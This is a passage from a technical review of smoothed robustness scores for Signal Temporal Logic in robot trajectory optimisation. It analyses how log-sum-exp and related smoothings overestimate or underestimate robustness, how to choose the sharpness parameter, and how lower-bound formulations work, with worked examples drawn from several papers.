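$$\max_i \tilde a_i = \tilde a_j \le a_j + O_j \le \max_i a_i + \max_i O_i.$$

For a true minimum, let $j$ be the child with the smallest exact value instead:

$$\min_i \tilde a_i \le \tilde a_j \le a_j + O_j \le \min_i a_i + \max_i O_i.$$

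In both cases the true operator passes on at most the largest error among its children. Replacing the true operator with a smooth one then adds the error of that one replacement, which is at most $o_v$. Therefore

$$O_v = o_v + \max_{u \in \text{children}(v)} O_u.$$

The same argument gives $D_v = d_v + \max_u D_u$ for the largest underestimate. Applying the recursion from the leaves upwards bounds the error at the root by the largest sum of node errors along any path from the root to a leaf. Welikala and colleagues derive this recursion with an interval for each node. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* had already bounded the error of nested log-sum-exp with a separate sharpness at each level.

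For the plain log-sum-exp score, $o_v$ is $\log(m)/\beta$ at a maximum over $m$ children and zero at a minimum, and these values are swapped for $d_v$. So only the maxima on a path can contribute to a false success. Errors on different branches do not add up, so ten "eventually" clauses joined by "and" have the same bound on the overestimate as the clause with the longest window has alone.

The derivation does not assume that the smooth function is monotone, so it also covers the softmax-weighted mean. However, the node bound that Welikala and colleagues use for this function depends on the spread of the entries, which isn't known until the trajectory is. Computing a numerical bound in advance requires either the spread-independent bound or limits on the margins.

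The formula "eventually always goal" can produce a false success when it requires a robot to reach the goal within 51 steps and then stay for 20 samples. At β = 10, the outer maximum can add up to $\log(51)/10 = 0.39$ to the score, and the inner minimum can subtract up to $\log(20)/10 = 0.30$. If the robot stays 0.05 metres short of the goal throughout, both errors reach their limits and the score is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.39 = +0.04. If the robot has to stay for 40 samples, the inner minimum subtracts 0.37 and the score is −0.03. The sign is now correct, but only because the inner error cancels more of the outer error. A designer who tests the score on the second formula could wrongly conclude that β = 10 is high enough for the first.

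### Why "until" produces exact ties

Log-sum-exp overestimates a maximum most when many entries are equal. For an "eventually" over distances, many entries are equal only if the robot stands still or keeps a constant distance. Damera and colleagues show that "until" can produce exact ties even while the robot moves.

Suppose a robot arm must stay out of a zone until it picks up a part, and must pick up the part in a window that opens some time after the start. Each step in the window is a candidate pick time, and its value is the smaller of the pick margin at that step and the lowest clearance from the zone up to then.

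Now suppose that the arm dips into the zone to a depth δ before the window opens, and never goes as deep again. Every candidate comes after the dip, so the lowest clearance is −δ for all of them. If the pick margin at a candidate is at least −δ, the smaller of the two is −δ. If the arm has reached its pick pose when the window opens and stays there, all the candidates tie at −δ, even if the arm's clearance varies during the window.

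By contrast, a dip inside the window lowers the value only of candidates at or after the dip, so the trajectory still satisfies the formula if the arm has already made a valid pick at an earlier candidate.

The exact robustness after an early dip is −δ. If $n$ candidates tie, log-sum-exp adds at least $\log(n)/\beta$ at the outer maximum. The smooth inner minima pull the other way, because they can lie below the true minima. If they do so by at most $e$ at the tied candidates, the score is at least

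$$-\delta - e + \frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

The smoothed score is therefore positive whenever $\delta + e < \log(n)/\beta$. The inner error $e$ is small if the arm dips briefly into the zone and otherwise stays well away from it. The error is larger if many samples lie close to the depth of the dip, for example because the arm waits at the edge of the zone.

Suppose a robot has clearances of 0.5, −0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 metres at steps 0 to 4, and the goal margin is 0.4 at each of the candidate steps 2, 3 and 4. The robot clips the obstacle at step 1, so all three candidates have an exact value of −0.02. With β = 10, the smooth inner minima are all about −0.023. The outer log-sum-exp adds $\log(3)/10 = 0.110$, so the smoothed score is +0.087.

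Whether the early dip counts as a violation depends on the definition of "until". Damera and colleagues and *STLCG++* require the first condition to hold from the step at which the formula is evaluated. Gilpin and colleagues and Welikala and colleagues require it only from the opening of the window. Under this second definition, the early dip doesn't violate the formula, so there is no false success. But the formula then also allows the arm to enter the zone before the window opens, and an engineer who wants to forbid this has to add a separate "always" clause.

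### Measured scores on two violating trajectories

Damera and colleagues evaluated several smoothed scores on fixed trajectories of two simulated robots. They did not optimise anything in this evaluation, so the numbers measure the error of the scores themselves.

One robot is a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle that drives and turns, in a square workspace with 10-metre sides. It must be in a green disc at some point during a 2-second window and stay out of a red disc until then. It must then reach a blue disc and stay there for 2 seconds, and it must always avoid an obstacle and remain in the workspace. The trajectory cuts up to 1.5 centimetres into the red disc for 21 samples, then waits 2.3 centimetres outside it until the window opens. The vehicle is in the green disc at all 21 samples in the window, so all 21 candidates tie.

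The exact robustness is −0.015, but the plain log-sum-exp score is +0.024. Damera and colleagues chose the sharpness at each node so that its worst-case error was 0.1 metres, which gives β ≈ 30 for the outer maximum. The inner minima subtract about 0.062 because so many samples lie near the edge of the red disc, and the tie at the outer maximum adds the full 0.1. Adding these errors to the exact robustness gives −0.015 − 0.062 + 0.1 = +0.023, almost exactly the measured value. With the same inner error, the vehicle could have cut nearly 4 centimetres into the disc before the score turned negative.

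The other robot is a seven-joint Franka Panda arm that works beside a person. It must stay out of a zone reserved for the person's reach until it has picked up a part. On the way to the part, it overshoots 1 centimetre into the zone for 18 or 19 samples, then waits at the pick pose through the whole one-second pick window. With a sample every 0.02 seconds, this window has 51 candidates, which again all tie.

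| Trajectory | Tied candidates | Worst-case error per node | Exact robustness | Plain log-sum-exp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 21 | 0.1 | −0.015 | +0.024 |
| Robot arm | 51 | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.023 |

The unicycle's values are in metres. The arm's margins are fractions of each predicate's threshold. Its scores are medians over four similar trajectories and cover only the "until" part of the specification. The other parts hold on all four trajectories.

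Damera and colleagues constructed these trajectories to produce the tie, so the measurements confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice. The violations are also small compared with the allowed error per node. Still, it is normal for an arm in a shared workspace to arrive early and wait for its time slot, and a centimetre of intrusion into a zone reserved for a person may matter.

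The overestimate also affects trajectories that satisfy the specification. A second unicycle trajectory clears the red disc by 0.3 metres, which gives it an exact robustness of 0.300. Its plain log-sum-exp score is 0.357, which has the right sign but overstates the margin by almost 6 centimetres.

### Negative scores on satisfying trajectories

Smoothing can also give a negative score to a trajectory that satisfies the formula. Log-sum-exp does this at "and" and "always", and the other two functions do it at "or" and "eventually". Lowering the score everywhere removes false successes but gives more satisfying trajectories a negative score.

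Gilpin and colleagues mention a narrow tunnel as a case where a solver finds no path because its score is too conservative. Suppose a robot takes 100 samples to drive through a tunnel and has 0.1 metres of clearance on each side when centred. If it stays centred, the exact robustness of "always clear of both walls" is 0.1, but log-sum-exp over the 200 clearances gives $0.1 - \log(200)/10 = -0.43$ at β = 10. Any other path through the tunnel scores lower, so a solver that requires a nonnegative score rejects them all. It accepts the centred path only if β is about 53 or more.

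Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured the effect of such an underestimate when log-sum-exp is used at the minima and the softmax-weighted mean at the maxima. They first proved lower bounds on the error of this combination at each node. Increasing β reduces the error but can't eliminate it in general.

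Han and colleagues then compared this score with an exact reformulation, which adds variables to the problem instead of smoothing. On planning problems with linear dynamics and a horizon of 25 steps, they started both methods from the global optimum, which they had computed by mixed-integer programming. The objective combined robustness with control effort and speed, and lower values were better. The exact method stayed at the optimum in all four scenarios. The smoothed method moved away from it, worsening the objective by between about 2% (from 3.94 to 4.00) and 9% (from 27.69 to 30.10, in a scenario with doors), even though the researchers had searched for the best β for each problem.

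The results on their nonlinear example were less clear. From 100 random starting points, the solver failed to find a solution 14 times with the smoothed score and 19 times with the exact reformulation. The best trajectories from the two methods had nearly equal exact robustness, 0.79 and 0.80. A conservative score therefore need not make a problem harder to solve in practice, if some trajectories have enough margin.

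The loss can be larger when the margin is small. On the arm's violating trajectories, a lower bound that uses log-sum-exp at the minima and mellowmax at the maxima is about 0.13 below the exact robustness. Damera and colleagues note that this bound would reject trajectories whose exact margin is smaller than that error. The error is more than twice the depth of the violation that the plain log-sum-exp score missed.

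For a safety requirement, rejecting a satisfying trajectory is usually less harmful than accepting a violating one. After a false rejection, the planner returns no path or a less efficient one, and someone can investigate. A false success looks like a real one until someone computes the exact robustness. That takes only one more pass through the evaluation graph with true minima and maxima, so there is little reason to skip it for a finished trajectory.

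### Between the samples

Even exact robustness covers only the sampled time steps, and Damera and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to the motion between those steps. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of their paths appear to clip obstacles between samples.

The gap between satisfaction at the samples and satisfaction in continuous time is separate from the smoothing error, so a higher β doesn't remove it. *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL* (2020) points out that mixed-integer planning, which uses no smoothing, has the same problem when it discretises a continuous system. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), satisfaction at the samples implies continuous-time satisfaction only under certain conditions on the sampling and the signal.

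A speed limit is one such condition for obstacle avoidance. The unicycle moves at no more than 1 metre per second, and samples are 0.1 seconds apart. Every instant is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the unicycle is always within 5 centimetres of a sampled position. If all sampled clearances exceed 5 centimetres, it also stays clear of obstacles between samples. "Eventually goal" needs no such margin, because a unicycle that is in the goal at a sample has reached it.

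More general methods build the continuous-time requirement into the optimisation problem. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) criticises methods that check STL only at sparse points and proposes a smooth form of the continuous-time constraints. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also defines correctness by continuous-time robustness and replaces the nested minima and maxima with a smooth formulation.

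## Choosing the temperature

The temperature, 1/β, controls the size of the smoothing error and how the gradient spreads over the signal's samples. A high β keeps the error small, but the gradient jumps between samples. With a low β, many samples contribute, so over a long horizon the few that violate the formula may have little effect on the gradient.

### From an error allowance to a value of β

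Log-sum-exp over $m$ entries errs by at most $\log(m)/\beta$. A designer who can tolerate an error of ε at one node therefore needs

$$\beta = \frac{\log m}{\varepsilon}.$$

Damera and colleagues set β this way at every node of their evaluation graphs. The allowance ε affects β much more than the window length does. Halving ε doubles β, whereas increasing the window from 51 samples to 5,100 raises the required β only about 2.2 times.

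In a nested formula, the worst-case errors add up along each path from the root to a leaf. With the same β everywhere, the rule becomes

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_v \log m_v,$$

where the sum runs over the nodes of a path that can err in the direction that matters, and the path with the largest sum decides.

Suppose a robot must reach a goal within 51 steps and then stay for 20 samples, and the designer allows the score to overshoot the exact robustness by at most 0.01 metres. In the plain log-sum-exp score, only the outer maximum can overshoot, so β must be at least $\log(51)/0.01 \approx 393$. At this β, the inner minimum can lower the score by up to $\log(20)/393 \approx 0.008$. A robot that stays 5 centimetres short of the goal throughout, which scored +0.04 at β = 10, now scores −0.048. If the formula lets the robot choose between two goals with an "or" below the "eventually",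 the "or" adds a second maximum, and the required β rises to $\log(51 \cdot 2)/0.01 \approx 462$.

The other two functions overshoot at the inner minimum instead. For the softmax-weighted mean, the bound that doesn't depend on the spread replaces $\log m$ with $W\big((m-1)/e\big)$, where $W$ is again the Lambert function.

| Function, with its mirror image at the minimum | Node that can overshoot | β for an overshoot of at most 0.01 | Largest undershoot at this β |
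|---|---|---|---|
| log-sum-exp | "eventually", 51 entries | 393 | 0.008 |
| mellowmax | "always", 20 entries | 300 | 0.013 |
| softmax-weighted mean | "always", 20 entries | 152 | 0.014 |

These values are set for the worst case, and the actual error is often smaller. In the robot arm example of Damera and colleagues, the allowance was 0.2 per node, but the overshoot was only 0.07 because the inner minima lowered the score by about 0.13.

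A designer can also leave β low and raise the threshold for accepting a trajectory. At β = 39.3 the overshoot in the 51-sample example is at most 0.1, so any trajectory that scores above 0.1 satisfies the formula. The higher threshold also makes the solver reject more trajectories that satisfy the formula by a small margin.

### The unit of β

The exponent $\beta a$ has to be a pure number, so β has the inverse unit of the predicate margins. In the example, β is 393 per metre, or 0.393 per millimetre. If someone converts a map from metres to millimetres and leaves β at 393, the smoothing becomes a thousand times sharper.

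Values from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing what the margins measure. For the outer maximum, Damera and colleagues use a β of about 30 per metre in the unicycle experiment and about 20 in the robot arm experiment, where margins are fractions of a threshold. In the arm's margin for the zone reserved for the person, one unit is 20 centimetres, so its β is equivalent to about 98 per metre of clearance, more than three times the unicycle's. In the margin for the tolerance around the pick pose, one unit is 5 centimetres, so the same β is equivalent to 393 per metre.

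Dividing by thresholds also sets the error allowed in each predicate. An allowance of 0.2 means 4 centimetres at the edge of the zone, 1 centimetre at the pick pose and 0.05 metres per second at the speed limit. If 4 centimetres is too much near a person's hands, the user can lower ε for the whole formula or divide the clearance by a smaller number.

Han and colleagues used β = 25 for their nonlinear example, where the margin of a disc of radius $r$ is $r^2 - d^2$ at distance $d$ from its centre. This margin is a squared length, so β has units of inverse squared length. At a small distance $s$ inside the edge, the margin is about $2rs$, so a β of 25 acts like 50 per unit of length for a disc of radius 1, but 25 for a disc of radius 0.5. The same collision depth therefore has less effect at a small obstacle than at a large one, which a designer may not have intended.

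### What a high β costs

When only two samples have margins near the minimum, their weights depend on β times the difference between those margins. One sample's weight rises from 10% to 90% as the difference changes by $4.4/\beta$, which is 15 centimetres at β = 30 per metre and 1.1 centimetres at β = 393 per metre. At the higher value, a small change in the trajectory can therefore shift almost the whole gradient to another sample. More generally, a limit given by Damera and colleagues implies that the gradient of log-sum-exp changes by at most β/2 times the change in the margins. At β = 393, a one-millimetre change in the margins can change the gradient, whose entries always sum to 1, by up to 0.2.

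A robot between two parallel walls shows what this does to an optimiser. If $x$ is the robot's distance from the centre line, one wall has the margin $c + x$ and the other $c - x$, where $c$ is the clearance at the centre. The smoothed minimum and its derivative are

$$c - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(2\cosh \beta x\big), \qquad -\tanh(\beta x).$$

Gradient ascent with step size $s$ replaces $x$ by $x - s\tanh(\beta x)$. Near the centre, $\tanh(\beta x)$ is about $\beta x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by about $1 - s\beta$, and the robot settles at the centre only if $s\beta < 2$. A step size of 5 centimetres meets this condition with β = 30, but with β = 393 the iterates end up alternating between points 2.5 centimetres to the left and right of the centre. With a step size below 5 millimetres, the robot would settle, but it would need about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance from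 a bad starting point. The exact score has the same problem at any fixed step size, since its derivative jumps between −1 and 1 at the centre.

A larger β also concentrates the gradient on fewer samples. A sample receives less than 1% of the worst sample's weight when its margin is more than $4.6/\beta$ larger. This difference is 15 centimetres at β = 30 and 1.2 centimetres at β = 393. At β = 393, only a handful of samples contribute in most trajectories, so smoothing the score loses most of its benefits, such as rewarding progress on several requirements at once.

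Subtracting the largest entry before exponentiating prevents numerical overflow. This does not change the score or the gradient, so it does not reduce the oscillation between the walls.

Han and colleagues treat the two problems as one. They warn that a large β makes the exponentials grow rapidly, causing "numerical instability". This explanation holds only for a direct implementation. Their proof of an error bound factors the smallest entry out of the sum in the smooth minimum, and in that form no exponential exceeds 1.

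Overflow could still have been a risk in their nonlinear example, because squared distances grow quickly. At β = 25, a direct implementation of the smooth minimum overflows double precision when a margin drops below −28.4. For a disc of radius 1, the margin reaches that value about 5.4 length units from the centre. The robot can travel up to 25 units in this example, so such margins are plausible.

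The warning is still useful for their solver, which uses sequential quadratic programming. Near a tie, a quadratic approximation of the score is accurate only over a distance of roughly $1/\beta$, so a high β can make the solver take short steps or fail even when no exponential overflows. Han and colleagues report no experiment that separates this effect from overflow. Repeating a failed run with the shifted formula would be a simple test. If the run still fails, overflow was not the cause.

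### What a low β costs over a long horizon

Suppose an "always" node has $k$ samples at the lowest value $a$ and $N$ others that lie a gap Δ above it. (Here $k$ counts samples and is not the sharpness, which some papers also call $k$.) In the gradient of the smooth minimum, the weight of a sample is proportional to $e^{-\beta a}$ for the first group and to $e^{-\beta(a+\Delta)}$ for the second. The $k$ lowest samples together receive

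$$\frac{k e^{-\beta a}}{k e^{-\beta a} + N e^{-\beta (a + \Delta)}} = \frac{k}{k + N e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

If the lowest samples are the ones that violate the formula, their part of the gradient is what acts on the violation. With β and Δ fixed, that part tends to zero as $N$ grows. Mellowmax has the same gradient at a single node, so the same happens there.

The softmax-weighted mean does somewhat better. If $W$ is the weight in the formula above, the derivatives for the $k$ lowest samples sum to $W\,[1 + \beta\Delta(1-W)]$, which is larger than $W$. But at a fixed β the sum also tends to zero as the horizon grows.

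Setting β from an error allowance ε only partly helps. With $\beta = \log(m)/\varepsilon$, the factor $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ equals $m^{-\Delta/\varepsilon}$, so for large $N$ the second term in the denominator grows like $N^{1-\Delta/\varepsilon}$. Damera and colleagues conclude that the gradient weight on the violation tends to 1 if the gap Δ is larger than ε and to 0 if it is smaller. Samples within ε of the worst one can therefore dominate the gradient if there are enough of them.

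A robot arm that waits beside a forbidden zone produces many such samples. After 18 or 19 samples inside the zone, the arm waits at a gap of 0.075 above the deepest point of the violation. The allowance is 0.2 per node. When Damera and colleagues lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds, the arm just waited longer.

| | 10 s | 80 s |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the wait | 287 | 3,787 |
| β at the inner minima | about 30 | about 41 |
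| Gradient weight on the samples inside the zone | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Part of the torque gradient that passes through these samples | 3.62 | 0.67 |

The last row gives the Euclidean norm of the gradient with respect to the arm's scaled motor torques, which the optimiser adjusts. This norm falls by a factor of 5.4, so the loss of weight also shrinks the gradient that the optimiser uses.

Inserting $k = 18$ in the formula gives weights of about 0.37 and 0.10, well above the measured ones, because the arm is at its deepest point only briefly and shallower samples count for less. Damera and colleagues replace $k$ with an effective count, $\sum_i e^{-\beta\delta_i}$, where $\delta_i$ is the height of sample $i$ above the deepest one. Effective counts of roughly 8 at 10 seconds and 6 at 80 seconds reproduce the measurements, and they report that the corrected formula stays within 5% of the measured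 weights.

The increase in β from 30 to 41 slowed the decay. If β had stayed at 30, the weight at 80 seconds would have been about 0.02.

The gradient weight on the unicycle's violation also fell, from 0.68 when it waited 3 seconds beside the red disc to 0.19 when it waited 130 seconds. Sparsemax, a smooth function that gives zero weight to samples far enough from the extremum, kept a weight of 1 on the violation in both examples.

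A low gradient weight slows the repair of a violation. Damera and colleagues optimised the arm's torques with a corrected log-sum-exp score that has the same gradient weights and never exceeds the exact robustness. Starting from a violation of 1 centimetre, the trajectory took a median of 4.5 updates to satisfy the specification for the 10-second task, 10 for the 20-second task and 17 for the 40-second task. In the longer tasks, more of each update went into moving the arm at time steps when it was already outside the zone. A shrinking gradient alone would not explain the delay, because their solver normalises every update by the size of the gradient.

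Solving the formula for β gives the sharpness at which the violating samples receive at least half of the gradient:

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{N}{k}.$$

For the arm's 80-second task, with 18 equally deep samples, this gives β = 71, compared with 41 from the allowance. But the gap Δ depends on the trajectory. If the arm waited half as far above the deepest point, β would have to be 143. Damera and colleagues point out that nobody knows the gap when choosing the allowance, and that it changes during optimisation.

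### How people choose β in practice

Much of the literature treats β as a parameter to tune by hand. Welikala and colleagues observe that earlier papers argued for high values for accuracy, or low values for more cautious solutions, but offered no systematic way to choose. Their own error bounds are meant to provide one. Han and colleagues ran a grid search over β on their linear benchmarks, but gave no reason for using β = 25 in the nonlinear example.

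Annealing starts the optimisation with a low β, so that many samples contribute, and raises it over the iterations to reduce the error, which avoids committing to a single value. Leung and colleagues say that β can be annealed during gradient descent, and they suggest combining this with many starting points for problems with many local minima. *STLCG++* calls annealing common practice in deep learning.

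*STLCG++* describes only one schedule, in an example where gradient descent has to find the time window during which a set of noisy signals stays positive. Over 5,000 steps, β rises along an S-shaped curve, and a second parameter that sharpens the window's edges rises with it. The method found a window consistent with the one used to generate the data. But there was no comparison run with a constant β, and because both parameters changed together, the result doesn't show what annealing β contributed. Leung and colleagues don't compare a schedule with a constant value either, so the advice in both papers rests on a plausible argument and on habit.

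Annealing log-sum-exp from a low β also produces large overestimates at every "eventually" at first, because log-sum-exp goes to infinity as β approaches zero. Leung and colleagues incorrectly write that a β near zero gives the mean of the entries.

Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 0.05 - \rho)$, using the target margin from a planning example by Leung and colleagues, and the robot waits 5 centimetres short of its goal for 51 samples. At β = 10 the smoothed score is +0.343, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. They stay zero until β passes 39, so this requirement has no effect on training before then. Starting the schedule above that value, or using a function that doesn't overestimate the maximum, avoids the problem.

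Increasing β also changes the score of an unchanged trajectory. For a robot with a constant clearance of 0.5 metres over 51 samples, the log-sum-exp score of "always clear" rises from 0.11 at β = 10 to 0.46 at β = 100. A training curve can therefore rise even if the controller hasn't improved, so it is safer to plot the exact robustness.

A formula can also use several values of β. Welikala and colleagues give the minima and the maxima separate parameters, and their error bounds also allow a different value at each level of the formula. This helps with the plain log-sum-exp score, where only the maxima can cause a false success. In the 51-sample example, the designer can keep β = 393 at "eventually" and use β = 30 at "always". The overshoot is still at most 0.01, and the gradient within each 20-sample stay spreads over all samples within about 15 centimetres of the worst one. However, the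 inner minimum can then lower the score by up to 0.1 instead of 0.008.

If the errors at all levels matter, separate values of β have no such advantage. A common β of 693 is enough to keep the total error of an outer node with 51 entries and an inner node with 20 below 0.01. Splitting the allowed error equally between them requires a β of 786 at the outer node and 599 at the inner one. Any split that lowers β below 693 at one level raises it above 693 at the other. Damera and colleagues give every node the same allowed error in all their experiments, so their results don't show whether an uneven split would train better.

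### An ablation from 1 to 10,000

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of β in training in *Bridging Perception and Planning*. They trained a neural network to plan a vehicle's path from camera images and an STL formula, using log-sum-exp for the maxima and its mirror image for the minima. For the ablation, they varied β from its default of 300 and kept the data split, training schedule and optimiser settings fixed. A path counts as a success if it satisfies the formula, avoids collisions and respects the vehicle's limits on movement. The last column gives the largest possible error at a node with 80 entries, the length of the planned path.

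| β | Validation success (%) | Test success (%) | log(80)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.33 | 55.00 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 53.00 | 53.00 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 63.33 | 63.00 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 64.88 | 65.00 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 70.75 | 69.50 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 69.00 | 68.00 | 0.0004 |

The table has no row for the default of β = 300. In the other ablations, the default settings give 73.50% on validation and 71.00% on test, which are presumably the results for β = 300.

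Low values of β clearly did worse. The loss pushes the smoothed score towards a target of 0.2, but for β up to 10, the smoothing error over a long window can be more than twice this target. An "eventually" formula can then reach the target on a path that never enters the region, and the loss stops correcting the path. The network still succeeded in more than half of the cases at β = 1, probably because the loss also rewards staying close to an expert's path and away from obstacles.

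The evidence against high values is much weaker. Ye and colleagues say they chose their β because a very large one produces sparse and ill-conditioned gradients. Yet raising β from 1,000 to 10,000 worsened the test-set result by only 1.5 percentage points. At β = 10,000, a sample whose value is 0.001 from the extremum has a relative weight of $e^{-10}$, so this network trained on something very close to the exact robustness. Even a margin of 0.01 would overflow single precision at this β without the shifted formula, so the software presumably used that formula.

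Differences of this size may also be noise. The table gives one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, and success fell by 2 points between β = 1 and β = 5 before it rose. If there were 400 test episodes, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of 2.3 points from sampling alone. Raising the target margin from 0.2 to 1.0 had a larger effect than β did at the high end, lowering test success from 71% to 62%.

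The formulas in this ablation contain no "until" and no nested temporal operators. Ye and colleagues excluded "until" because they expected its nested minima and maxima to make training unstable. The result therefore supports a β in the hundreds or thousands for their margins and for shallow formulas. It does not show how a high β behaves when an "eventually" contains an "always", or when an "until" divides the gradient among 51 candidates.

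## Smoothed scores that never exceed the true robustness

The plain log-sum-exp score can exceed the exact robustness because log-sum-exp lies above the maximum. If every smooth function in the evaluation graph lies at or below the operator it replaces, the score of the whole formula is a lower bound on the exact robustness, however deeply the formula is nested.

### Proof by induction over the evaluation graph

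Take a formula in which "not" appears only before predicates, so that the graph has nothing but minima and maxima above its leaves. At some node, let $a$ be the exact values of the children, $\tilde a$ their smoothed values, $A$ the true minimum or maximum and $Q$ its smooth replacement. Assume that $\tilde a_i \le a_i$ for every child. Then

$$Q(\tilde a) \le A(\tilde a) \le A(a).$$

The first inequality holds because $Q$ never exceeds $A$. The second holds because raising an entry can't lower a true minimum or maximum. So the smoothed value of this node is also at most its exact value. The two values are equal at the leaves, so by induction the bound holds at the root.

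The proof doesn't need $Q$ to be monotone, so it also covers the softmax-weighted mean. Damera and colleagues prove the bound in this form.

They also allow errors at the leaves. They smooth the distances in the robot arm's predicates because a distance has a kink at zero. Each smoothed margin is at most 0.01 below its exact value, and this error adds to the node errors along each path. For "until", they merge the inner minima into a single node, so each path crosses one maximum and one minimum regardless of the window length. With an allowance of 0.2 per node, the smoothed score for the arm's "until" is therefore at most 0.41 below the true robustness.

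### Log-sum-exp for minima, softmax-weighted mean for maxima

Gilpin and colleagues replace every minimum with log-sum-exp and every maximum with the softmax-weighted mean, so the score is a lower bound on the exact robustness at every β. In the five-sample task with β = 5, "eventually goal" scores 0.343 and "always clear" scores 0.159. The whole formula scores 0.092, below the exact robustness of 0.2.

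They also prove that the score approaches the exact robustness as β grows. Their proof requires β to be inversely proportional to the gap between the two largest entries of a maximum, so β is infinite when those entries tie. The theorem still holds, because the bound that doesn't depend on the spread gives a finite value for every trajectory, $\beta = W\big((m-1)/e\big)/\varepsilon$, where $W$ is the Lambert function. The proof also uses the same ε for a node and for the whole formula, although the errors of nested nodes add up. Dividing ε by the number of nodes on the longest path corrects this error.

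Gilpin and colleagues write the robustness of release, the operator that replaces a negated "until", as a maximum over minima. This leaves out the case where one condition holds throughout and the other never does, so a trajectory of that kind satisfies the formula but gets a negative score at any β. The error can only lower the score. Release should be a minimum over maxima, and the induction also covers that form.

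For their main comparison, Gilpin and colleagues simulated a differential-drive robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal within 11 time steps. Each run started from a random position, heading and control sequence. They maximised one of three smoothed scores and then computed the exact robustness of the result. The third score, built from arithmetic and geometric means, keeps the sign of the exact robustness but isn't smooth everywhere.

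| Score maximised | Mean exact robustness | Standard deviation | Mean time per run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin's score, β = 1 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 11.876 |
| Log-sum-exp | −0.120 | 0.336 | 11.867 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −5.467 | 1.240 | 0.463 |

Each method got 20 runs or 100 seconds, whichever produced more runs. At these speeds, that means 20 runs for each of the first two scores and a little over 200 for the arithmetic-geometric mean. The difference of 0.294 between the first two is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper states β = 1 only for its own score. If log-sum-exp also ran at β = 1, it could overestimate an "eventually" over 11 steps by up to 2.4. An inflated value at "eventually" reduces that requirement's weight at the conjunction above it, so the optimiser may have neglected the target and the goal. A higher β might have narrowed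 the gap.

The result for the arithmetic-geometric mean is harder to interpret. Gilpin and colleagues optimised it in MATLAB with the solver fmincon, and the other two scores in Python with SciPy's sequential quadratic programming. They caution that this makes the times incomparable, but it also makes the robustness values incomparable, since different solvers can stop in different places. They attribute the low value to local optima and the non-smooth objective, which is plausible, but the change of solver could also explain it.

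The table compares the final results of each optimisation and doesn't test the guarantee. At β = 1, the smooth minimum over 11 clearances can lie 2.4 below the true one, so the score could easily be negative on a trajectory with an exact robustness of 0.174. A negative score would have done no harm here, because the solver maximised the score and nobody compared it with zero. The sign error in the paper's printed gradient also did no harm, because the software computed all gradients numerically.

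In a similar scenario, a low β of 2 made the robot arrive early at the target and the goal and stay several extra time steps in each. Longer stays score higher because every additional sample inside a region raises the softmax-weighted mean. Gilpin and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a robot that stays longer than it has to can tolerate some disturbance. In another test, the robot had to stop at up to three charging stations on the way to its goal. The solving time grew roughly linearly with the number of time steps and the number of stations, whereas mixed-integer programming scales exponentially in both.

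LB4TL, a lower bound designed for training neural-network controllers, looks different but is closely related. It starts from two identities for pairs, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$ is a standard building block of neural networks:

$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

LB4TL replaces ReLU by softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, in the minimum and by swish, $x/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, in the maximum. Softplus lies above ReLU and enters with a minus sign, while swish lies at or below ReLU and enters with a plus sign, so both results are lower bounds. Writing them out gives

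$$a - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta(a-b)}\big) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(e^{-\beta a}+e^{-\beta b}\big), \qquad b + \frac{a-b}{1+e^{-\beta(a-b)}} = \frac{a e^{\beta a}+b e^{\beta b}}{e^{\beta a}+e^{\beta b}}.$$

These are the log-sum-exp minimum and the softmax-weighted mean of two entries. LB4TL is therefore Gilpin's score with each large node replaced by a balanced tree of pairs. The pairing doesn't change the minima, because nested log-sum-exps give the same result as a single one.

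Computing the maxima in pairs does change the score, and usually reduces the worst-case error. One pair errs by at most $0.28/\beta$, and a balanced tree over 51 entries has six levels, so the total error is at most $1.67/\beta$. The softmax-weighted mean of all 51 entries at once can err by $2.15/\beta$. The tree needs to be balanced because a chain that adds one sample at a time has 50 levels, and the same calculation then only guarantees an error below $14/\beta$.

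### Subtracting the largest overestimate

A simpler fix keeps log-sum-exp for the minima and uses mellowmax for the maxima. Mellowmax is log-sum-exp minus its largest possible error. This shifted log-sum-exp score is 0.049 for the five-sample task at β = 5.

This is lower than Gilpin's 0.092. At the same β, the shifted score never exceeds Gilpin's on any trajectory, because mellowmax is at most the softmax-weighted mean of the same entries. Mellowmax and the log-sum-exp minimum are also both monotone, so lower values at the children cannot raise the result. The shifted score has the advantage of being monotone, so improving a margin never lowers it.

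*Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) presents a compiler that applies the shift at every "or" in a formula. The formulas are written in a variant of STL in which events, such as arriving at a waypoint, start the time windows, and weights rank the requirements. The compiler turns each formula into constraints on the robot's current position and velocity, which a controller enforces without a clock. Malik proves by induction over the compilation rules that the compiled score never exceeds the exact robustness.

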